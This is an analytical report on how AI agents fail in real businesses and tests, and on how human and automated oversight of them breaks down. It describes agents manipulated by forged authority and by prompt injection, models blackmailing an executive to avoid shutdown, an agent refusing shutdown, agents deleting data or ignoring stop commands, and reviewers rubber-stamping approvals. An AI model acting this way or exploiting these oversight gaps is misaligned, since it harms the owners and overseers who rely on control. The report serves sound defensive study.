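In November 2025 Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal test Claudius, an agent running a vending machine, for three weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that the agent started with $1,000 and could make individual purchases of up to $80 by itself. Joanna Stern, who ran the test, writes in an article republished by To Vima that the first version of Claudius kept to its rules when only a few colleagues were in the Slack channel. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them exchanged more than 140 messages with the agent and persuaded it to announce a day of free goods. Another cited a fake company rule and told it to stop charging, and all prices dropped to zero. The agent also approved the purchase of a PlayStation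 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

The second version, with the newer model and Seymour Cash, held out for a while, until the same journalist produced forged board papers that suspended the chief executive's authority and all for-profit sales. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the model lost track of its goals more easily because its context window had filled up with instructions and conversation. That may be part of the reason, but the forgery would probably have fooled some agents that had just started, too.

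Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson reported far better results in June 2026. He told Fortune that the office vending machine had done so well after six months that it became boring, and that he did not think humans could do much better. Lichtenberg quotes no accounts to support this, and Petersson's company builds such systems. The claim is still plausible for a vending machine, which Petersson calls one of the agents' best businesses because it is so simple to run.

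Agents with more complicated businesses have done worse. Andon Labs gave Luna a corporate card and $100,000 to open its San Francisco shop, on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). After about five months, slightly more than $60,000 was left, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI model alone had cost about the same amount. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* says that Luna was "down $62,000" after four months. This may be a slip for "down *to* $62,000", which would fit etailment's figure.

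Even the smaller loss probably omits some costs. The balance fell by roughly $40,000 despite $20,000 in sales, so spending was about $60,000. Five months' rent ($37,500) and the AI costs ($20,000) account for $57,500 of that. This would leave only about $2,500 for stock and wages, so Andon Labs presumably paid some of the costs from other funds.

Luna had the same weakness as Claudius, but with employees instead of customers. It approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. It also priced one book at $48 when the usual price was $25. Mona's café in Stockholm has not made a profit either. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that on most days the café has fewer than 10 purchases, and that the cost of running the model often matches or exceeds the day's revenue.

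These businesses show what agents do over months with real money and real people, which a short test cannot. But each is a single case, with no comparable human-run shop. Many new shops lose money, so the specific errors are better evidence about the agents than the losses are.

### Agents whose goal or continued use is threatened

Claudius gave away money because it was too accommodating, but an agent might also pursue its goal against the wishes of its principal. Anthropic tested this in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), using 16 models from several developers. Each model acted as an email agent in a simulated company, with a harmless business goal. In some versions, the company planned to replace the agent. In others, the company's new direction conflicted with the agent's goal. Some versions combined the two.

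In the best-known scenario, the agent read emails showing that an executive intended to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

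The researchers contrived the scene, placing the threat and the means of blackmail side by side and leaving the agent few other ways to keep its goal. A model might treat such a set-up as fiction or as a test. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The difference suggests that tests may understate the behaviour, though a model's statement about its situation does not prove how it arrived at an action.

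Anthropic responded to the objection by saying that an agent should not blackmail anyone, even in a contrived situation. This is a fair standard for a safety test, which looks for what an agent could do under pressure. But the percentages are not estimates of how often this happens in real offices, and Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in actual use.

The rates describe models from 2025. Anthropic has since published *Teaching Claude why*, which it describes as research on how it reduced agentic misalignment. In 2026, the agent Vendo refused a Fortune employee's request to shut itself down and hand control back to a human. Lukas Petersson spoke of a possible self-preservation instinct. But Vendo had also rejected an order backed by a forged letter, and a shopkeeper should not close the shop because a customer says so. The refusal would be more worrying if the instruction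 had come from Andon Labs.

### Keeping a long task on course

The easiest way to catch a false completion report is to check for the outcome in the system where it should appear. The company should have software look for the order in the supplier's records rather than ask Vendo whether it has bought the supplies. Such checks can also help the agent while it works. Woo and colleagues cite research in which a monitor detected problems and added a note to the tool's result, naming the problem and the tools available to fix it. The success rate on ToolMaze rose from 10.9 to 28.1 percent across four models. Most attempts still failed, and these checks catch only problems that someone has thought to define.

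Intermediate checkpoints keep errors from spreading through the rest of the job. Wang and colleagues observe that companies often have to choose between a report at the end and approval of every step, and argue for controls in between. Suppose, continuing the earlier arithmetic, that a reviewer catches every error and the agent redoes any stretch of work that contains one. If the only review comes after 100 steps, the agent needs an average of about 273 steps to produce a correct result. With a review after every tenth step, it needs about 111. Real reviewers miss some errors. Redoing a stretch also doesn't help if the agent has already sent an email or a payment that nobody can take back, so the best place for a checkpoint is just before such an action.

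Spending limits cap the loss from these failures, but only for the kind of transaction they cover. The newsroom's $80 limit applied to purchases. A PlayStation 5 costs several times that, so presumably someone had approved the order or changed the limit. More importantly, the limit didn't stop the agent from setting every price to zero. A shop also needs a minimum price that the checkout system enforces and a weekly cap on total spending, since an agent can waste a budget on many small orders of gloves and napkins.

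An agent can meet a target in a way that defeats the target's purpose, so a company should also track the figures that would get worse if this happened. Anthropic could tell that the fall in discounts was misleading because it also counted refunds and store credits. Profit alone would not have been a safe measure for Luna either. According to etailment, Petersson said that more ruthless models had been more profitable in tests, so a company that rewards only profit may get an agent that treats its staff badly. But when a company adds measures, they can conflict, and a person then has to decide which matters more.

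The remedy for drift is to repeat the goal and the standing rules at regular intervals. The harness can insert them into the context window each morning, which would have returned Luna's attendance policy to the model's context without anyone at Andon Labs having to ask. Somebody must keep the inserted text up to date, or the agent will follow outdated rules. The text must also reach the agent through a channel that customers cannot write to. In the newsroom, the forged board papers in effect restated the shop's goal, and the agents had no reliable way to tell that the papers did not come from their principal.

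## Agents that obey or inform the wrong person

Any agent that receives messages from several people may have trouble telling whom to obey, as the newsroom agents did. It may act on an instruction from someone with no authority to give it, for example by changing a supplier's bank details in response to an email. It may also give one person's information to another. If a supplier asks what a competitor charges, the invoice agent might look up the answer in the ledger and send it.

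### Why an agent has trouble knowing whom it serves

The company's instructions reach the model as text, just like the emails and attachments it opens. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes instructions and data "fundamentally indistinguishable". That is a little too strong, because the harness labels some text as coming from the company and some as coming from the user, and the agents in the study rejected several false claims of authority. But the labels are also text, so they have the same weakness as rules in a prompt.

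The labels also usually allow for only one user. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that when several people write to an agent, the software puts all their messages in the single place reserved for the user and adds each name as ordinary text. Most training examples also pair one person's request with a good response, and later training typically reduces people's preferences to a single score, which does not show whom a response served or at whose expense. Models trained this way tend to help whoever is writing to them. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents defaulted to satisfying the most urgent, recent or forceful speaker.

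According to Yang and colleagues, an agent used by n people should choose, from the actions that the rules permit, the one with the highest total w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, where Uᵢ measures how well the action serves person i and wᵢ is that person's priority. The agent may not serve a junior person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from a senior one, or reveal private information to anyone who lacks permission to see it. To follow these rules, it has to know who is writing, what priority they have and who may see what. An office agent often has to infer all of this from the conversation.

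### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira and colleagues studied the problem in early 2026 with six agents built on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to tools, memory and messaging. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and two (Doug and Mira) used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could run any command on its own virtual machine and rewrite its own instructions. The agents used email and the chat service Discord. Each had an owner, who had set it up and controlled it, and everyone else was a non-owner.

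Twenty AI researchers wrote to the agents over two weeks, and the organisers encouraged the researchers to try to break the systems. The paper describes eleven cases, the last of which happened after the two weeks ended.

| | Situation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A non-owner asks for a secret to be kept | Ash wipes its own email set-up |
| 2 | Non-owners give the agents orders | The agents carry out most of them, and Ash hands over a list of 124 emails |
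| 3 | A non-owner asks for an owner's emails | Jarvis sends them with private details included |
| 4 | A non-owner tells two agents to keep replying to each other | The exchange lasts at least nine days |
| 5 | A non-owner sends about ten very large emails | The owner's email server stops working |
| 6 | A user asks about politically sensitive news | The model provider's service cuts off Quinn's answers |
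| 7 | A researcher complains that a public post names him | Ash makes ever larger concessions and agrees to leave the chat server |
| 8 | A non-owner poses as the owner | Ash deletes its own files and reassigns administrative access |
| 9 | One agent teaches another to download papers | They solve the problem together |
| 10 | A non-owner can edit a document that an agent takes its rules from | Ash removes people from the chat server and tries to shut down other agents |
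| 11 | A non-owner posing as the owner makes a false accusation | Ash emails it to its contacts |

### Obeying a non-owner

In the first case, a researcher who did not own Ash emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep this secret. Ash agreed, but then revealed in a public Discord channel that a secret existed. The researcher asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, and when she kept pressing, it suggested the drastic alternative of resetting its whole email account. It asked her to confirm, and when she did, it reset the account.

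Ash lost access to its email, and its owner had to set everything up again by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website. The paper later overstates the damage by saying that Ash deleted the owner's "entire mail server", since the reset affected only the software on Ash's machine.

Ash asked for approval before it acted, but it asked the person who wanted the email deleted. The owner, who stood to lose the account, knew nothing about it. A company that relies on approvals should therefore have the harness select the approver, because a model left to choose may well ask whoever made the request.

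Most of the requests the agents obeyed were less dramatic. Doug and Mira listed, created and transferred files for a non-owner who gave no clear reason. Doug refused another non-owner's request to arrange a meeting with its owner, but revealed the owner's private email address in the exchange.

### Disclosing an owner's secrets

In the third case, the researchers gave Jarvis a fictional owner called Danny and planted emails in his mailbox that contained a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. A non-owner, who claimed to be working on a project with an urgent deadline, asked for the Social Security number. Jarvis refused, but when the non-owner asked for the emails, it sent them in full, including the number.

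The direct request mentioned something obviously sensitive, while the request for emails looked like ordinary office work. An honest colleague could have made the second request for a good reason and received the same private details. So a company cannot prevent this kind of leak just by training people or agents to spot suspicious requests. It also needs a check on what the reply contains and who will receive it.

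### What the agents refused, and what the study can show

The paper also describes five attempts that did not go as the researchers planned. In one, an agent refused to spread a malicious message to other agents. In another, an agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email, however the researcher framed the request. Jarvis refused to alter stored emails directly, although it was technically able to. Doug and Mira rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over his accounts. In the last case, Doug refused a non-owner's request to move a file, while Mira, which ran on the same model, complied. Doug then warned Mira, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy.

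The agents rejected an email from the supposed owner, which said the owner's Discord account had been stolen. Their check was weaker than it looks, because they asked that same account, and a thief controlling it would have given the same answer.

Shapira and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate failure rates. A single example proves that a failure can happen, which matters a great deal where attackers can keep trying. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. Eleven cases against five do not amount to a failure rate of 69 percent, because the researchers left out some unsuccessful attempts, were looking for failures, and included a case of useful cooperation among the eleven.

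The study also cannot be used to rank the models. Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, was involved in most of the worst cases, but the researchers did not give every agent the same tests. The software was at an early stage, and the set-up was unusually permissive. The same mistakes might do less damage at a company with tighter permissions.

### Instructions hidden in content

An agent that opens a document, web page or email to extract a figure may also follow any text in it that reads like a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection. People without an account at the company can do this if they can get text in front of the agent, as any supplier can when an agent processes invoices.

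The tenth case shows why this can be hard to notice. Ash had accepted a shared document as a source of standing rules, and a non-owner could change it afterwards. Ash treated the later changes as rules, although the owner had never seen them, and passed the document to another agent without being asked. However, an agent in the study recognised and rejected hidden instructions in several forms. Models can evidently learn to resist many such attempts, but a company should still assume that some will succeed and limit what the agent can do in those cases.

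### How often models reveal private information

Reid and colleagues report that models leaked private information in roughly 40 percent of tests on summarising meetings, even with explicit privacy instructions. The figure comes from *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4 on 20 artificial meeting transcripts. In each transcript, three people discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and make clear that the colleague must not find out. They also mention something that everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The colleague and a fifth person then join. The model had to write a summary for all five.

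GPT-4 included the secret in 39 percent of its summaries and ChatGPT in 57 percent. Mireshghallah and colleagues ran each test ten times, and GPT-4 leaked the secret at least once for 80 percent of the transcripts. If every transcript had carried the same 39 percent risk, GPT-4 would have leaked at least once for about 99 percent of them (1 − 0.61¹⁰), so some meetings were evidently riskier than others. The researchers counted only exact matches with the secret's wording, so they may have missed paraphrased leaks. Telling GPT-4 to work step by step did not help, and it leaked the secret in 40 percent of those summaries.

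A low leakage rate can also be misleading. InstructGPT, an older model, revealed the secret in only 9 percent of its summaries, but 64 percent of them left out the information that everyone needed.

The 40 percent figure comes from 2023 models and should not be applied to today's. Newer studies still find leaks, though on different tasks. *ConVerse* (2025) tested models in conversations with another agent that deliberately sought private information. The attempts succeeded about 85 percent of the time against GPT-5, 73 percent against Claude Sonnet 4 and 38 percent against Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also the least useful of the three at its task. These rates are not comparable with the 39 percent, because nobody in the meetings was trying to extract the secret.

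Agents leak more private information in longer conversations. In *MAGPIE* (2025), a test of privacy among several agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 often revealed much of their private information by the second or third round. GPT-5 took longer, but every model leaked eventually. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models with several users and found that privacy violations increased as the conversation went on. A company that tests its agent only with single questions will probably underestimate the risk.

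### Safeguards and their limits

**Authenticated senders.** The harness can check which account sent a message before the agent acts on it. In the impersonation case, a researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed this in their existing channel, because Discord gives each account a permanent number, but accepted the name in a new private channel. A check in the harness would have compared the numbers every time. Reid and colleagues also recommend rechecking authority at each sensitive action, since a person's permissions can change during a long task.

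Authentication shows which account sent a request, but a thief may be using that account. It does not show whether the sender is entitled to make the request, so the company has to record who may ask for what. It also offers little protection against hidden instructions, because a genuine colleague can unknowingly forward a document that contains them.

**Separate contexts.** The company can start a fresh context window for each person or task. If one customer's details never enter the window used to answer another, the agent cannot repeat them. But the agent's memory and access must be separated too. A separate window would not have protected Danny's emails, because Jarvis could still open his mailbox. The company therefore also needs to apply least privilege for each requester.

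Keeping conversations separate can also cause an agent to lose warnings about a sender. In the impersonation case, Ash had already marked the researcher's requests as suspicious, but that record did not carry over to the new channel. The harness should therefore store these warnings and apply them to every conversation.

An agent can often do its job with placeholders instead of the data itself. A payroll agent could write "send [salary of employee 114] to [manager of employee 114]", and other software would check that this is permitted and fill in the salary and the address. The model never receives the salary, so it cannot disclose it. In a related method, the agent writes a small program to process the data, and the software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden transfers.

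This works well for salaries and account numbers, which sit in labelled fields, but badly when the agent has to read the data to do its job, as when it summarises a complaint. Somebody also has to set rules in advance for who may receive each item, and a mistake in those rules would let the data through.

**Checks on outgoing content.** A filter that inspects each message before the agent sends it would probably have caught the Social Security number in Jarvis's reply, since such numbers have a fixed format. Hints about a colleague's illness are harder to detect because their wording varies. A stricter filter would catch more of these hints but also block more legitimate messages. Reid and colleagues add that information can leak across many messages, and that a pattern of refusals can itself reveal something. A filter that examines one message at a time would miss both.

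The meeting summary is hard to protect with any of these safeguards because the recipients are genuine, the agent needs the transcript, and the secret is an ordinary sentence. The software could leave out whatever people said before a recipient joined. That would have protected every secret in the 2023 test, but it would also have removed the deadline, which the three colleagues mentioned before the others arrived. For a meeting like this, someone who heard the secret should read the summary before it goes out.

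## Why people who supervise agents miss errors or act too late

Many safeguards against agents' mistakes rely on a person who approves an action, reads a summary or watches the agent work. To prevent harm, she has to see what the agent is doing, recognise that something is wrong, have time to act, and make the agent stop. Any of these four steps can fail, and so can repairing the damage afterwards. Even if each of the four worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, she would stop only about two-thirds of harmful actions (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

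### Where supervision has failed

Wang and colleagues found failures at all five steps among their 695 incidents. The table gives one case for each step and the number of incidents with that kind of failure. An incident can count more than once. The numbers cover only incidents that became public, so they don't measure how often such failures happen.

| Step | Case | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
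|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the action | An agent tidies a desktop and removes a folder of family photographs | 19 | 19 |
| Recognising the error | A consultancy's report cites research that does not exist | 114 | 38 |
| Having time to act | An agent exports 45,000 customer records | 6 | 54 |
| Making the stop take effect | An agent keeps deleting emails after its user tells it to stop | 25 | 17 |
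| Repairing the damage | An agent wipes a whole drive partition | 22 | 20 |

A user asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, to clean up the desktop, and it removed about 15 years of their photographs. The user missed the error only because they could not see which files the agent was removing. Anyone would have recognised the mistake from a list of the files.

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned an A$440,000 report from Deloitte on the system behind its penalties for jobseekers. The report's readers had the full text. According to Fortune (2025), it cited academic papers that do not exist and contained a fabricated quote from a federal court judgment. Wang and colleagues say that Deloitte produced these passages with tools built on GPT-4o.

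The report was dated 4 July 2025. Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher, spotted the errors after publication and alerted the media, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations received a journalist's enquiry about them. The first press article appeared on 22 August, seven weeks after the report's date, according to a letter from the Department of Finance. Deloitte (2025) apologised in October and agreed to refund part of the fee. The employment department published a replacement that month, and its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026.

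An invented reference looks just like a real one, so a reader can recognise it only by looking up the work. The case doesn't prove that anyone trusted AI too much, because a reviewer who never looks up references would also miss one that a human colleague had made up.

Errors in code that an agent writes can be just as hard to spot. An agent from the software company Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, which let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with this flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

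Someone sent a financial services firm's agent a request worded as routine administration, and the agent exported 45,000 customer records. The firm's system logged the export only after the data had left, so a supervisor reading the log would have recognised the problem, but too late to stop it. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which also left no time to react.

A director at Meta who works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, saw an OpenClaw agent start deleting her Gmail inbox. She knew at once that this was wrong and repeatedly told it to stop, but it kept deleting emails. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program there, she had permanently lost more than 200 emails.

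A stop command typed into the conversation can fail to stop the agent. The harness may not pass the command to the model until the current step has finished. The model then receives it as more text, which it may not follow, just as it may not follow a rule in the prompt. And if the agent has already started a script that deletes emails one after another, the script will keep running no matter what the model outputs next.

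Even when people manage to stop an agent, the damage it has already done may be irreversible. Google's Antigravity agent was supposed to clear one project's cache but deleted the user's entire drive partition. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Another agent, while trying out a booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place.

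### Automation bias and approval fatigue

When a supervisor sees a harmful action and still approves it, the cause is often automation bias, which means checking a machine's output too little. The essay *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a flight-simulation experiment that Skitka and colleagues published in 1999. Some participants had an automated aid that usually warned them of problems but sometimes failed to. They relied on it instead of doing their own monitoring and missed 41 percent of the problems, while participants without an aid missed 3 percent.

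Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. Attention also declined in Norman Mackworth's experiments of 1948 to 1950, in which people watched a clock-like display for rare signals. Within half an hour, they were detecting far fewer of them.

Heavy workloads and too much trust in the agent often occur together, but they need different remedies. A clerk who approves 200 payments a day will probably check each one more carefully if the number falls to 20. But if she trusts the agent because it has been right for a year, she may still approve all 20 without opening an invoice.

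Accepting an agent's proposals without checking them can be sensible in each single case. Suppose one action in 50 is harmful and a proper check takes three minutes. A clerk who checks every action then spends two and a half hours checking, on average, for each harmful one she finds. If her manager counts the payments she processes but not the errors she catches, careful checking only makes her look slow.

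### How often users approve an agent's requests

The largest body of data on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. That rate alone doesn't prove users were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless, and an attentive user would also approve 97 percent if only 3 percent deserved refusal.

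Users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves certain commands. For 5 percent of users, the rule covered every command, and for another 43 percent it was broad enough to have almost the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

To find out what users miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more requests.

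This is the best direct evidence of approval fatigue with AI agents, but it has limits. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so developers protecting their own company's data might be more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent compares different people. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing permission requests with an automated check. Even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

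Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but they let the agent work and step in when necessary.

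That may be true of many of them, but not every interruption catches an error. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Users also have more opportunities to interrupt an agent that runs without approvals. Those who reached 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, so they may have differed from the others from the beginning.

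### Do reviewers of agents' code become less careful?

Software teams usually review a change before adding it to a product. The author submits it as a pull request, and a colleague can comment on it, ask for changes or approve it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in open-source projects, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

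Reviewers approved 30.1 percent of agents' pull requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 percent in the second half. The rise is larger when all the reviews are sorted by the reviewer's experience at the time, from 27.9 percent in the least experienced tenth of reviews to 42.4 percent in the most experienced tenth. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent between the same two tenths. The approval rate for humans' pull requests in the same projects fell over these months, so reviewers did not become more lenient towards everybody.

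The data fit two explanations for this, habituation (a loss of attention through repetition) and justified trust. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the better one, because reviewers who had simply learned that the agents were reliable would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before. Their argument is not convincing, because better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of the quality of their code. Reviewers still did not approve everything, and even the most experienced group approved fewer than half of the pull requests.

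### Two hundred actions a day

A supervisor can also miss errors because there is too much to check. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day, 4 of which are harmful. Checking all 200 at three minutes each takes 10 hours. A reviewer who works eight hours gets through 160, so 40 remain. After five working days, a full day's worth of actions is waiting.

A supervisor who has to approve 200 agent actions a day can keep up if she spends only one minute on each, which takes 3 hours and 20 minutes in total. But if 4 of those actions are harmful and she catches only half of them at that speed, 2 get through every day, or about 40 a month. The company's records will still list every action as approved by a person.

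If the agent starts doing twice as much work, the company needs a second reviewer, faster checks, or a rule that lets some actions through unchecked. Hiring is the slowest of these, and the reviewer can speed up without anyone deciding on it, so the quality of review may fall by default.

### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied how one software company dealt with this problem. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

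The average number of pull requests per active developer rose 109 percent, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of this was due to AI. The researchers' main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI raised output by about 46 percent. By the end of this period, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI.

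Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, partly because there were more developers, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The company coped mainly by using automated reviewers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 (baseline) | 2.0 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
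| Share that an automated reviewer checked | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares understate the change because there were about 310 pull requests afterwards for every 100 before. If the shares apply to the same months, the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99, and the number with a written comment from a human reviewer rose from about 39 to about 65. Reviewers therefore did at least as much work in total, but it covered a much smaller part of the code. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

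### Did review hold up?

Despite this, the usual signs of trouble did not appear. Developers merged about the same share of pull requests into the product as before. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code.

Much of the human review may have been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers may have replaced it well. Most pull requests had no written comment from a person even before the change, so the company may have lost less protection than the table suggests. AI-written changes also got about 9 percent more human comments than others of the same size by the same author in the same month, whereas one would expect fewer if nobody had been reading them.

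But these measures can miss a great deal of harm. The share of pull requests that get merged is a poor measure of quality when reviewers have become more lenient. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, which becomes less likely as fewer people read the code. A security hole like Lovable's reversed login check can remain for months without causing a revert. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't cover defects, outages or the difficulty of maintaining the code later.

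When the revert rate is stable, people can also miss a rise in the number of reverts. The researchers estimate that at the April 2026 level of AI use, each developer produced about 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests as before. If each revert did as much damage as before, total damage rose even though the revert rate did not.

The study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that review stayed effective. To show that, the company would need to count outages and security flaws over several years, or assign some pull requests at random to careful human review and compare the faults later found in them with those found in the rest.

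Research on other projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when a human used AI to write an open-source pull request, people usually closed it without any explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merge agents' pull requests faster than humans', but that pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests that showed signs of AI use than of other pull requests. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a small number of very active contributors may account for much of it.

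### Fewer requests, with better information

The most obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to require approval only for actions that could do serious harm. Suppose a company requires approval for 20 of the 200 daily actions, and these include 3 of the 4 harmful ones. The reviewer can spend three minutes on each and finish in an hour. If she catches all 3, 1 harmful action gets through, compared with 2 when she checked all 200 quickly.

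Such a rule would not need to cover much of an agent's work. When Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, Claude classified only 0.8 percent as irreversible. However, a reversible action may still be expensive, and the rule has to identify harmful actions in advance. At the financial firm, a rule based on the number of records would have stopped the request for 45,000 of them, but a rule based on wording would have let it through because it was worded as routine work.

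No experiment in these studies compares requiring approval for selected actions with requiring it for every action. Claude Code can present a plan for a whole task before it starts, and users reject 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of requests to run a single command. This is encouraging because people evidently think about the plans. But they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show that they catch more dangerous actions this way.

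A preview of an action's effects helps with both seeing and recognising. The clerk who approved the cleaning contractor's bill would have had a reason to stop if her screen had shown that the payment would leave the contractor overpaid by $4,500. A list of the folders to be removed would probably have saved the photographs.

The best evidence that better information helps reviewers comes from tests of an automated reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, used artificial attacks to test the check that replaces permission requests in Claude Code. Anthropic then improved the check, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. People might benefit from the same context, but it would give them more to read, and tired reviewers may skip it.

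An agent could also flag when it is unsure, so that the reviewer knows where to look. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that its questions are somewhat related to difficulty. Anthropic warns that the agent may still ask at the wrong moments. Errors that the agent doesn't flag are also the hardest to catch, and a reviewer who relies on flags will check them least. A company should therefore use flags only to add checks.

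### Stop controls outside the conversation

A reliable stop control must work whatever the model outputs. The harness can provide a button that ends the program and any scripts it has started. The company can also cancel the agent's credentials, so that the mail server or bank rejects its next request. Somebody should test both in advance, including from a phone, and at least two people should know how to use them.

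The evidence for this comes from incidents, not experiments. Wang and colleagues found that users who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation. The Meta director regained control only when she ended the program on her computer. When an Amazon Alexa speaker played music at full volume at 2 a.m. and its owner could not stop it from his phone, the police had to enter his flat and unplug it.

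A stop button only helps if someone is watching the agent, and even then the stop can come too late for actions already under way. An Australian telecommunications company's agent kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and switching it off would not have brought back the technicians already on the road. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also create new problems, for instance if it has recorded a payment but not yet sent it.

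For that reason, the harness should also be able to stop the agent without a person. Claude Code does something similar. After its automated check has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must ask for manual approval again. This could catch a series of suspicious actions, but it could not catch one deletion that passes the check.

### Seeded errors and rotating reviewers

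A company can add harmless test errors to the requests a reviewer sees and record whether she catches them. In Anthropic's study, one planted command per tester helped show what users were missing, which couldn't be learned from the 97 percent approval rate.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study cannot show whether such tests keep reviewers more alert when they expect further ones. Measuring how well a reviewer catches errors also takes many tests. If a clerk gets one planted error each working day and catches 10 out of 20 in a month, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. A manager should not judge her on that result, though the combined result for ten clerks would be fairly informative. The software must also block planted payments, even if the clerk approves them.

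Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many of an agent's pull requests, and having a second person check long runs of approvals by the same reviewer. They did not test either idea. Rotation may prevent habits from forming, but it takes away the reviewer who knows that part of the code best. Extra checks on long runs seem more promising because they take little extra work and leave the experienced reviewer in place.

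### Automated reviewers

Automated review is the remedy with the most evidence behind it. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 percent), and its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that it had let through, so adding their review to the automated check would have raised the number of blocked commands to just 943.

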